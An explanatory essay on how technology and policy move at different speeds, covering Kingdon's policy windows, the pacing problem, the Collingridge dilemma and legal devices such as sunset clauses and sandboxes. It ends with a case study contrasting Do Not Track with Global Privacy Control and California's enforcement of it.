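# Technology and Policy Timescales, and How Designers Can Work with Policy Windows

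## What a policy window is and what designers can bring to it

A policy window is a short period in which a government can make a large change to its rules, because a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics have come together. The idea comes from political science, where researchers use it to explain why governments neglect some subjects for years and then legislate on them in a hurry. It matters to people who design computing systems because their work follows a different timescale. A small team can build a new privacy setting and test it with users in a few months, but the legislature that could require it may ignore the subject for a decade, then hold hearings within weeks of a scandal. Agencies that call for scientific evidence often want it within days or weeks, as Yang, Wong and colleagues (2024) note in *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration*.

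Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies and designs how people use computing systems. Yang and colleagues, who are researchers in HCI, design, law and policy, define policy as the principles, guidelines and written rules that an authority, organisation or government adopts, as well as the making and applying of those rules. This definition covers both statutes and an app store's terms for developers. "Designer" likewise covers anyone who shapes how a computing system works or is used, including HCI researchers, engineers and the people who write technical standards.

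Yang and colleagues see policy as one of three forces that shape the social effects of computing, along with the design of the system and the habits of the people who use it. In their example, whether an AI diagnostic system gives patients more accurate diagnoses depends on the software, on how clinicians fit it into their working day, and on what malpractice law makes them liable for. A designer who improves only the software may see little change in the clinic.

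### The route of a rule

A rule passes through several stages, and a technical design can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | Where a technical design can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Officials decide that a subject deserves their time | A study or prototype makes a harm visible, or gives it a name |
| Drafting | Legislators and their staff write the text | A working system shows what the text could feasibly require |
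| Adoption | The legislature votes | A demonstration answers the objection that nobody could comply |
| Rulemaking | An agency turns the statute into detailed rules, usually with a draft and a period for public comment | Designers send in test results and alternative designs |
| Standards | Technical bodies agree specifications that a law may cite or rely on | Designers write the specification |
| Application | Companies and public bodies change their systems and procedures | Designers work out what a vague duty means on a screen |
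| Enforcement | Regulators and courts act on violations | Designers build tools that detect violations, or testify as experts |
| Amendment | Legislators or agencies revise the rule | Studies show how the rule has worked, and newer designs offer a replacement |

Real rules don't always follow this sequence. Some never go through rulemaking, and standards bodies may start work before a law exists or finish long after it takes effect. Designers have also had effects at the later stages, which are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues describe researchers who redesigned a US Postal Service manual and, in doing so, changed the policies on how small businesses can use the post. They also describe Kirkham, a computer scientist who spent seven years bringing cases to courts and tribunals, mainly to learn how the law operates in practice. The litigation produced documents, such as correspondence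 inside technology companies, that a researcher would struggle to get another way. On several occasions, the cases also changed the law.

According to Yang and colleagues, many policymakers bring in designers only after choosing a goal and translating it into system requirements. By then, a designer can improve a consent menu but can no longer ask whether a consent menu was the right answer.

Designers who miss a stage of the policy process in one place may still reach it in another. The United States, for example, has no single national law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. The states passed their own laws between 2002 and 2018, so anyone with a better design for such a notice could propose it to one state after another over those sixteen years.

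### Kingdon's three streams

The table doesn't explain why policymakers take up a subject in the first place, which the American political scientist John Kingdon examined in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). The book draws on interviews from 1976 to 1979 (247 of them, according to SuperSummary's study guide) with people involved in US federal policy, mainly on health and transport. Kingdon started from the "garbage can model" of Cohen, March and Olsen, an earlier theory of organisations where goals are unclear, time is short and the people taking part keep changing.

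Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of these from sudden events, feedback on existing programmes, and indicators such as accident counts. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists inside and outside government put forward, criticise and combine, often for years before anyone in power asks. Kingdon called this gradual preparation "softening up". Proposals that survive it tend to be technically feasible and to fit the values of the specialists who judge them. The politics stream consists of elections, party interests, pressure groups and the "national mood", which in practice means what politicians and their staff believe the public wants.

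An invented case shows how the streams meet. A research group builds a phone setting that lets an app see which district a user is in but not which street. For five years no official takes an interest. Then a stalker uses an app's location data to find a victim, newspapers cover the trial, and an election brings in a committee chair who campaigned on privacy. The problem now has attention, the political conditions have changed, and the setting is ready. The solution came before the problem that made it useful, which reverses the order in a textbook policy cycle. If the group had not built the setting, the committee would have chosen from whatever else was available, perhaps a longer consent notice, because attention often moves on before anyone can develop a workable solution from scratch.

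Somebody still has to connect the setting to the stalking case. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, a guide by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis to research with Kingdon's model, defines them as individuals who invest considerable time, energy and resources to promote a change. They may be legislators, officials, lobbyists or academics. Kingdon wrote that they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They do much of their work before the window opens, documenting the problem, getting to know the staff who will write the text, and finding out which objections will come up. When it opens, they argue that their solution solves the current problem, even if they first developed it for something else.

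A designer can play this part, but building the system is not enough. In Kingdon's account, a good prototype that exists only in a conference paper has little chance unless somebody brings it into government. Designers also have less power than legislators, who can pass a law that makes a company redesign its product and seldom have to do anything in response to a new one.

SuperSummary lists three reasons why policy windows close. The people involved may feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have; they may fail to get any action and stop spending effort on it; or the events that opened the window may fade from view. Kingdon's book adds a change of personnel and the lack of an available alternative. Designers can do the most about the lack of an alternative. Reaching the agenda also doesn't guarantee a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*,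 a report for the Brookings Institution, treats the two as separate hurdles and warns that a window can close before a solution has enough evidence behind it.

Kingdon compared a policy window to the launch window for a space mission. If a mission misses its window, it has to wait until the planets line up again. Brunner, whom Hudson quotes in *Policy Windows*, concluded that agendas reflect power but "also depend on chance".

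### Sudden events and public attention

The stalking case in the example is what political scientists call a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who has done most to develop the idea, limits it to sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, so officials and established lobbies get little head start. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, such events can reveal present and possible future harms, mobilise people around the policy failures behind them, and open a window for intensive discussion. They work differently from one policy area to another. An air crash fits the definition well, but many software harms fit it poorly because they build up slowly across millions of users and can't be photographed.

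Attention that rises quickly also falls. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) divided this cycle into five stages. In the first, only specialists care about the problem. In the second, people discover it with alarm and are enthusiastic about solving it soon. In the third, they realise what real progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (quoted in Cahn), though interest may occasionally revive.

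A tested design is most useful at the third stage. If legislators believe that a protection would be ruinously expensive or make products unusable, a working version with user data can show whether they are right, and roughly to what extent. Without one, legislators have only the estimates of interested parties.

In their 1985 paper *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood checked part of this picture against records of organisational activity in the US government. Activity peaked either during the period of greatest public concern or immediately after it. This supports the link between attention and government action, and suggests that a designer who arrives shortly after public concern peaks may not be too late. It does not show that public concern caused the activity, and government reorganisation may leave users no better protected.

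### Recognising a window in advance

Policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. An analyst can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a political opening that preceded a new law, and can explain the lack of one by saying that the streams failed to join. Because the streams model can explain either outcome, it gives little help to someone deciding whether to drop other work and write a submission.

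Loose definitions make this worse. DeLeo and colleagues report the complaint that researchers who use the model fail to define and measure its main concepts consistently. An earlier review of about 300 articles found that they used the same terms but did not all define them the same way. The model's defenders have responded by tightening it. An international network of scholars now systematically tests shared hypotheses, in more countries and at more stages of policymaking than Kingdon studied.

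The model is popular. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 English-language journal articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, and judged that 334 of them applied it in earnest. But popularity is weak evidence that the model predicts anything, and little of this research is about computing. Health, governance and the environment account for 65 per cent of the 334 articles, while technology is one of sixteen subject categories that share the last 19 per cent.

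Some policy windows open on predictable dates. Béland and Howlett, quoted on the web page *Focusing Event*, say that periodic elections and budget deadlines open windows, as crises do. Comment periods and scheduled reviews of existing laws are also predictable. A designer can find out in advance when an agency must publish its draft rules, but not when a scandal will break. Officials will be listening at these scheduled times, but political conditions may still not favor any change.

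### Design where no rule exists

Between windows, new technology keeps creating situations that no rule adequately covers. The philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), called these policy vacuums. Computers give people new capabilities, and these create new choices for which policies either don't exist or seem inadequate. Moor expected this to keep happening because computers are "logically malleable", meaning people can shape them to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. Some wrongs involving computers create no vacuum, such as the theft of a computer from an office, which ordinary theft law covers adequately. The pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, is a related but more general idea.

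A missing policy often comes with a conceptual vacuum. Moor's example is the protection of computer programs. Before legislators could write a sensible rule, somebody had to decide whether a program is an expression of an idea, which copyright would traditionally protect; a process, which would call for a patent; or perhaps an algorithm that nobody can own. People who understand how a system works can help answer such questions long before a bill exists, and a poor answer is hard to undo once it is in a statute.

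Meanwhile, the system's design determines how people are treated. Moor compared programming to building a house, where the builder must settle many details that the plans leave open. SABRE, a flight reservation service promoted by American Airlines, was biased towards the company's own flights and sometimes suggested one when a better flight was available. Braniff, a competitor that went bankrupt for a time, sued, arguing that the bias had contributed to its financial difficulties. Even a programmer who wanted a neutral service would have had to choose how to order the flights and how many to show on the screen.

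The same freedom lets a designer protect people before the law does. Yang and colleagues argue that new systems can fill "temporary policy vacuums", narrowing the gap between what the law protects and what people believe it should. The invented location setting would do this from the day a phone maker shipped it, and five years of use would give a later committee far better evidence than a laboratory test. But it would protect only the owners of that maker's phones, and the company could remove it in any update until a law required the setting.

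## Why software and law change at different speeds

A phone maker that has built a location setting like the one in the invented case above can put it on millions of phones in a few days, but a legislature will usually need years to make every phone maker offer it. Most of the difference comes from how many people have to agree to a change and how hard it is to reverse a mistake.

### What makes software fast

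Software costs little to revise. An engineer can change a default by rewriting a few lines, and the company can send the update to every device at almost no further cost, often without asking the user. It can also restore the earlier version if many users complain. This makes it reasonable to release a design before studying its effects. Companies often give a new design to one per cent of users, watch what they do, and then extend the design or drop it.

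A software change may need approval from only a product manager, an engineering lead and perhaps a lawyer. Users who dislike it can usually do little except leave. Competition also pushes companies to release quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that an AI company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

Some computing systems are expensive to revise. Developing a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. AI still advances quickly because companies are willing to spend the money.

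### What makes law slow

Suppose a US senator introduces a bill to require the location setting on all phones. A committee has to take it up, both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it. Any of them can stop the bill, although a two-thirds vote in both chambers can override a veto. In the European Union, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on its wording.

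If the bill passes, an agency may then write rules, and it has to answer significant public objections before it publishes the final version. Phone makers can then sue, and a judge can strike the rule down if the agency has explained its reasoning badly. Agencies know this, so they compile long records before they propose anything. The threat of a lawsuit therefore delays even rules that nobody challenges.

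Gathering evidence also takes time. People have to be harmed before anyone can count the cases and connect them to the product, often using data that only the company holds. Standards bodies may still have to settle how large a "district" must be to hide where a person lives. Companies then get a transition period to change their products. With one year in the legislature, one year of rulemaking and one year of transition, the process takes three years, assuming no lawsuit or change of government.

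Some of this delay is worth having. A law binds people who never agreed to it, and a bad law is much harder to repeal than a bad software update is to withdraw. Consultation gives those people a chance to point out mistakes before the law passes.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the pacing problem in 2011. He argued that technologies were developing ever faster while the law was, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures deadlocked, agencies taking longer to make rules and courts taking years to decide cases. He expected some technologies to fall under rules written for older ones and others to have no meaningful oversight. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up, which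 is a stronger claim than that they are often late.

Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their example is the compute threshold, a rule that places extra duties on developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. When regulators chose this measure, training was the main way to make a model more capable. Developers have since found that they can also improve results by letting a model use more computing power as it works on an answer. A model below the threshold may therefore be more capable than regulators expected.

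The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980, is that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive. When a phone maker first let apps see where users were, it could have limited them to knowing the user's district, but few people had yet come to harm. Ten years later the harms were familiar, but delivery companies, advertisers and parents relied on exact locations.

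A faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma. Even if it could pass a law in a week, it would be guessing about effects that nobody had seen. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI: acting early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Designers can ease this a little. Testing a prototype with a few hundred users gives some evidence before the technology spreads, and a product whose risky parts are easy to switch off is easier to change later. But even when software is easy to update, a feature can be hard to change if the company's income depends on it.

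Experts on European AI policy largely expect the law to fall behind. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that tries to bring out disagreements among experts, whereas an ordinary Delphi study seeks consensus. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and nineteen the second. They were 29 different people in all, mostly academics, think-tank and NGO staff, and EU policymakers.

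In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Nobody thought it unlikely, and 86 per cent considered it undesirable. But the 81 per cent represents only 18 of 22 respondents. Only two people from industry took part in that round and one in the second. The survey also recorded experts' expectations, and people who work on AI regulation may accept the pacing problem because it is a common idea in their field. One respondent called it "an old argument and not universally true".

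### How far a capability can move while a law is in progress

Small differences in speed matter because AI capability can grow exponentially before a law takes effect. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* days, and a law takes *T* days from the first draft to the date when companies must comply, the measure doubles *T/d* times in that period and grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*).

One such measure is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then tests an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long professionals take, at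 which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical reanalysis of METR's data, puts GPT-4's at about 4 minutes, while METR puts GPT-5's at around 2 hours and 17 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196.5 days over the whole period it had measured. The horizon would grow about 6.9-fold in a year at the first rate and about 3.6-fold at the second.

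| Time the law takes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Growth if it doubles every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 48 times | 13 times |
| 3 years | 330 times | 48 times |
| 5 years | 15,600 times | 625 times |

Because the doubling time *d* is in the exponent, a modest error in it produces a large error in projected growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Over three years, however, a doubling time 10 per cent longer than 131 days gives growth of about 190 times, while one 10 per cent shorter gives about 625 times.

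The bottom row assumes that the trend will continue for five years, which is another reason not to trust the formula too far. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

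Growth in METR's time horizon is a poor guide to growth in useful work, and a worse one to growth in harm. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and much background knowledge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

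Harm depends on who uses a system, what they want, how many people it reaches and what protects those people. A model that can complete nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may do little damage alone until a small improvement lets it complete the tenth. Another model may become far better at mathematics without endangering anyone. Simple software can also do great harm if enough people use it, as the location data in the stalking case shows. So a law does not become outdated in proportion to the time horizon, which has risen 330-fold. The rise matters most for rules that contain a technical number, such as a compute threshold, and much less for a general duty not to deceive customers.

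### When technology is slow and law is fast

Some parts of computing change more slowly than statutes. Engineers specified IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in the 1990s, and network operators are still moving to it. The move is slow because nobody can update the whole internet at once. Each operator has to replace or reconfigure its own equipment, and gains little by going first.

Research can also be slow to reach industry. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) traces US patent citations to HCI papers from the 1980s to 2018. Patents cited 20.1 per cent of the papers from four leading HCI venues, a higher share than for leading venues in science overall. But on average, the patents came 10.5 years after the papers they cited, and this lag was growing. Several elections could therefore pass before a patent cited a design idea.

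Patent citations are an imperfect record of influence. Applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, and patent examiners add references, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper. Patents also don't always become products. The average includes late citations of well-known papers, which may have influenced products years earlier. Patents rarely cite research on theory, social computing or experience design, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly that work spreads. Still, the 10.5 years fit other accounts of HCI research. Multi-touch screens, for example, took 20 years or more to get from early research to commercial products.

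Legislatures can move very quickly in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of its introduction. Officials had already drafted much of the material for both laws, either for other purposes or for a future emergency, which fits Kingdon's account of ready-made solutions. Because the laws passed so quickly, legislators had little time to examine them.

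### Objections to the pacing claim

If a parliament can pass emergency laws like these within a week, its usual pace must depend partly on what its members want.

Critics of the pacing claim also point out that existing law usually covers new technology to some extent. The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), separated several problems that people tend to lump together as law "falling behind". A new technology may call for a new rule, but it may also leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make the old rule cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having it. Courts can often deal with uncertainty by interpreting the old rule, without a new statute. Meg Leta Jones, an American scholar of technology law, objects to the assumption that technology drives law. Legislators and courts decide what a new device counts as and which of its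 effects matter, and their decisions about the same device vary between countries.

The case of AI gives the critics some support. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies are already subject to contract law, criminal law and tort law (which covers wrongs such as negligence), and victims can seek compensation under these laws. The GDPR, the European data protection law, was also in place before ChatGPT. Ojanen and colleagues consider large language models hardly compatible with it and criticise the authorities for not acting. If they are right, the problem was a lack of enforcement, which a faster legislature would not have fixed.

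Delay can also benefit companies. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often benefits the companies it is supposed to control. As Carvão and colleagues summarise his argument, a company with a lot at stake has a stronger incentive to influence a rule than consumers who each stand to lose a little. A company that profits from exact location data makes more money each year that no rule restricts it. Its lobbyists may use the pacing problem to argue for doing nothing, telling legislators that the technology is moving too fast to regulate.

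Marchant's example of nanotechnology shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it, which Marchant takes as evidence of how long legislation can take. But existing chemicals law may have covered many of the materials, or Congress may never have seen a need to act.

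Defenders of the pacing claim can reasonably reply that existing law may apply in principle and still leave a victim without a practical remedy. With AI, responsibility may be spread among a model's developer, the company that built an application on it and the user, and the victim may not have the documents needed to show who was at fault. Courts can settle such questions, but only after somebody has suffered harm and paid for a lawsuit. Until then, companies and users don't know their legal position.

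Defenders of the pacing claim can also accept that lobbying causes delay. When many bodies can block a bill, lobbyists have many places to stop it, so slow procedures and deliberate obstruction reinforce each other. This reply is fair, but defenders who make it can no longer claim that technology alone creates the gap. The pacing claim is strongest for detailed technical rules and weakest for broad duties that courts and regulators can already enforce.

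What a designer should do depends on what is holding regulation back. If legislators lack evidence, a user study may help. If a regulator has the power to act but can't detect violations, a tool that finds them will probably help more than proposing another law. If a well-funded campaign opposes a rule, even a working prototype won't overcome it by itself.

### Legal devices for narrowing the gap

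Some people want to narrow the gap by slowing AI development. Lawmakers more often try to make the rules easier to revise.

A sunset clause ends a law, or part of it, on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so that outdated rules don't stay in force by neglect. The date also gives designers a predictable policy window in which to present new evidence. But legislators can renew a law without examining it closely. Congress originally set 16 sections of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful protection can also lapse because its renewal date falls in a politically bad year, and companies may put off investing in compliance if they expect a rule to expire.

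In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The regulator can see how the product works before writing rules for everyone, which helps with Collingridge's problem of missing information. But a sandbox can include only as many companies as the regulator's staff can supervise, and the ones that volunteer may be unusually careful. The trial may also miss harms that appear only among millions of users. Close cooperation can leave a regulator too sympathetic to the companies it supervises.

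Legislatures can set a law's aims in statute and delegate the technical details to an agency, or in the EU to the Commission, which fills them in and updates them. Changing a number in an annex this way should be quicker than reopening the law. But the agency needs expert staff, and it may have to go through drafting, consultation and litigation again. Delegation also moves decisions away from elected legislators, and courts can strike down a rule that exceeds the powers granted by the statute.

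The EU AI Act took years to draft, and experts in the European Delphi study rated six ways of keeping it flexible as technology changed. Eighteen people answered, and each could give an option up to five points, for a maximum of 90. Enough resources for enforcement scored highest with 80. Updates through delegated and implementing acts came next with 71, although one respondent said these had been slow in the past. Regulatory sandboxes came last with 61. The panel is too small for the exact order to mean much, but the wide lead for enforcement resources fits the critics' point that passing a law is only part of the work.

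Soft law avoids the legislature. The term covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that courts can't enforce directly. Marchant recommends it as a response to the pacing problem because organisations can write it quickly, change it easily and apply it across borders. Governments set up a plurality of the 634 AI soft-law programmes that Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected. Marchant and Gutierrez checked the programmes against more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

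The programmes that work tend to be enforced indirectly and seen as legitimate. Leading journals, for instance, refuse stem cell papers from researchers who have not followed agreed standards. Courts may also hold a company liable for ignoring a well-established code, and insurers may refuse to cover the company. Marchant admits that AI is a harder case, because following some guidelines would mean giving up profitable practices, such as manipulating users. In the Delphi study, 80 per cent of the experts who answered disagreed that EU policy should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice.

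Marchant's example of driverless cars suggests that soft law has a better chance of working when companies want to avoid formal regulation. Companies have a reason to follow government guidelines on these vehicles because formal regulation could cost them more. That reason weakens if they believe the legislature will never act.

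## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: a browser signal without and with legal force

Do Not Track (DNT) was a browser setting that asked websites not to track the user from one site to another. Companies could ignore it without penalty, and most did. The group writing its specification closed in 2019. The next year, other designers proposed Global Privacy Control (GPC), which works in almost the same way. But California treats GPC as a legally binding request, and between 2022 and 2026 five companies each paid more than $1 million in cases that involved it.

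### What the browser sends

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends separate requests for the page and for each image, script and advertisement. Many of these requests go to other companies' servers, which is how an advertising network can recognise the same person on a news site and in an online shoe shop. Each request includes short lines called HTTP headers, which give details such as the user's language. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control each add one more header.

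When a user turns on DNT, the browser sends the header "DNT: 1". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where browser makers and others agree technical standards for the web, also defined "DNT: 0", which means the user allows tracking. Under the final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), a browser sends neither if the user has made no choice. GPC has only one value, "Sec-GPC: 1", so users cannot give consent through it. According to MDN's *Sec-GPC*, a reference page for web developers, a missing header means that the user has not decided or does not object.

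Scripts on the page can read the Do Not Track (DNT) setting through the browser property navigator.doNotTrack, and the Global Privacy Control (GPC) setting through navigator.globalPrivacyControl. Zimmeck, Pandit and colleagues (2025) write in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* that DNT relied on headers alone, but the DNT specification includes navigator.doNotTrack.

The GPC property is useful because a script can read it immediately. Many websites use a separate consent tool to find out whether a visitor has opted out, and the page may load an advertiser's script before the tool finishes checking. By then the advertiser may have read its cookie and passed data to other companies. If the GPC property shows an opt-out, the page can avoid loading the advertiser's script at all, as Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Overview of the History, Laws,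 and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, a set of talks to California's privacy agency.

The two signals differ more in meaning. The DNT specification defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across several contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from. It doesn't define what a company has to do when it receives "DNT: 1". GPC is a narrower request, in terms that match California law, that a site not sell the user's data, share it with other companies or use it to target advertising in other contexts. The site may still use what it learns about its own visitors to choose which advertisements to show them, and it doesn't have to delete any data.

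### How Do Not Track lost its support

Before Do Not Track (DNT), people who wanted to avoid tracking needed a separate opt-out cookie from each advertising network, and they lost these whenever they cleared their cookies. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, traces DNT to July 2009, when Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype as a Firefox add-on. In December 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, called for a do-not-track system. Microsoft and Mozilla added DNT to their browsers in March 2011, and every major browser had it by the end of 2012. This was very quick for a research prototype, given that patents cite HCI papers after 10.5 years on average.

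W3C set up a working group in 2011 to decide how websites should respond to the signal, but its members never agreed. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, left in September 2013, complaining that the group had defined neither tracking nor the harm it wanted to prevent.

By then the members also disagreed about defaults. In 2012 Microsoft switched DNT on in the express setup of Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that the signal now expressed Microsoft's preference and not the user's. The specification supported their objection, since it required a general-purpose browser to leave the setting off until the user chose. It made an exception for browsers that people pick for their privacy. Roy Fielding, one of the specification's editors, changed the Apache web server so that it ignored DNT from Internet Explorer 10. The change lasted only a month, but companies that wanted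 to ignore the signal now had an argument for doing so. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

California enacted AB 370 in September 2013, while the group was still negotiating. The law required websites to disclose in their privacy policies how they responded to DNT, but a site could comply by stating that it did not respond to the signal.

W3C announced in January 2019 that the group had closed because adoption had not proceeded (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the DNT setting from Safari two months later, partly because an unusual setting makes a browser easier to recognise. Turning DNT on may therefore have made a few users easier to track. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025, but Chrome still offers it.

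### A right first, then a signal

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) began as a ballot initiative. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, was funding the campaign for it when newspapers reported in March 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Legislators can't easily amend a law that voters have passed, so they offered Mactaggart a deal. They passed the CCPA that June, within about a week of publishing its text, and he withdrew the initiative. In Kingdon's terms, the scandal supplied the problem, the initiative supplied a drafted solution, and the deadline for withdrawing it forced legislators to decide.

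The Act gave Californians the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. It covers businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue. "Selling" includes exchanging data for anything of value. In an example from Zimmeck and colleagues, a website sells data if it sends visitors' IP addresses to an analytics company in exchange for free statistics. In November 2020 voters approved amendments that extended this right to "sharing" data for advertising across different sites, whether or not anyone pays for it. The amendments also created the California Privacy Protection Agency.

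To use the right, people had to find a "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" link on each site. The state later adopted an optional icon for the link. A 2022 study by Maggie Van Nortwick and Christo Wilson, which Wilson presented in the agency talks, found that the vast majority of these links were at the bottom of the homepage. About 40 per cent had too little contrast with the background to meet the usual accessibility standard.

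GPC was meant to replace this search with one setting. According to PPC Land, a coalition that included the computer scientist Sebastian Zimmeck and the technologist Ashkan Soltani brought the proposal to W3C in April 2020 and launched it publicly that October. Mozilla, Brave, DuckDuckGo, Consumer Reports and two major newspapers supported it. The coalition didn't have to negotiate a definition of tracking, because the CCPA already defined what a person could refuse. It also didn't wait for W3C to finish the standard, which was still a working draft in 2026, six years after the proposal.

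The attorney general's first CCPA regulations, which took effect on 14 August 2020, already required businesses to accept browser settings and plug-ins that communicated an opt-out. In January 2021 Attorney General Xavier Becerra endorsed GPC by name on Twitter. Under the current regulation, a business "shall treat the opt-out preference signal as a valid request".

No state's privacy law or regulation mentions GPC, according to a Congressional Research Service memo that US Senator Ron Wyden (2026) attached to a letter to state regulators. California's rule describes a signal in a commonly used format, such as an HTTP header, and the state attorney general's website says that GPC qualifies. Regulators could therefore accept a better signal later without rewriting the rule.

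They have also settled the argument over defaults. Brave and DuckDuckGo switch GPC on for their users, and advertising associations asked Colorado's attorney general to require users to switch it on themselves. Colorado instead accepted default-on signals from browsers that don't come pre-installed on the device and are marketed by their makers as tools for opting out. California's agency likewise treats choosing a privacy-focused browser as a sufficient choice. This approach is close to the "UltraPrivacyFred" exception in the DNT specification, but a regulator could make companies follow it.

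### Enforcement

The first case came 19 months after Becerra's endorsement, and almost three more years passed before the second.

| Date | Company | Amount paid | What the company allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora, a cosmetics retailer | $1.2 million | Let other companies collect visitors' data in return for benefits, and ignored GPC |
| July 2025 | Healthline, a health information site | $1.55 million | Continued to share data with advertisers, including which articles people had read, after they had opted out |
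| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, a retailer | $1.35 million | Failed to honour opt-outs, including GPC signals |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied an opt-out only to the device and streaming service in use, even when the user had logged in |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports, a school sports company | $1.1 million | Made students accept tracking, with a faulty way to opt out |

The signal makes violations fairly easy to find. An investigator can switch GPC on, visit a website and record which companies still receive data. In the Sephora and Healthline cases, the state appears to have relied on its own investigators' signals, without needing a consumer to come forward. The Disney case depended instead on how the company linked a logged-in user's devices and services.

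Consumers can't sue a company under these state laws for ignoring GPC, so enforcement depends on how many cases the authorities can take on. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation and contacted companies that appeared to be ignoring the signal. At least fifteen states now have privacy laws that let residents opt out through a browser or similar tool.

Each law protects only that state's residents, and GPC doesn't show where a user lives, so some companies guess this from the user's IP address and ignore signals that seem to come from elsewhere. Wyden argues that this wrongly excludes students, soldiers and business travellers who are away from home, and people who use a virtual private network to hide their location. Three providers of consent tools told Wyden's staff that they honour GPC from everyone, which suggests that the guessing is a commercial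 choice. However, Minnesota's law expressly lets companies estimate residence from an IP address.

### The browser mandate and the 2024 veto

In 2024, many people could use GPC only by changing browser or installing an extension. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo had the signal built in. Chrome and Edge users needed an extension, and Safari had no option, according to Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups Want It To Be Hard To Use Your Privacy*. That year the California legislature passed AB 3048, which would have required an opt-out signal in every browser and mobile operating system. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 20 September.

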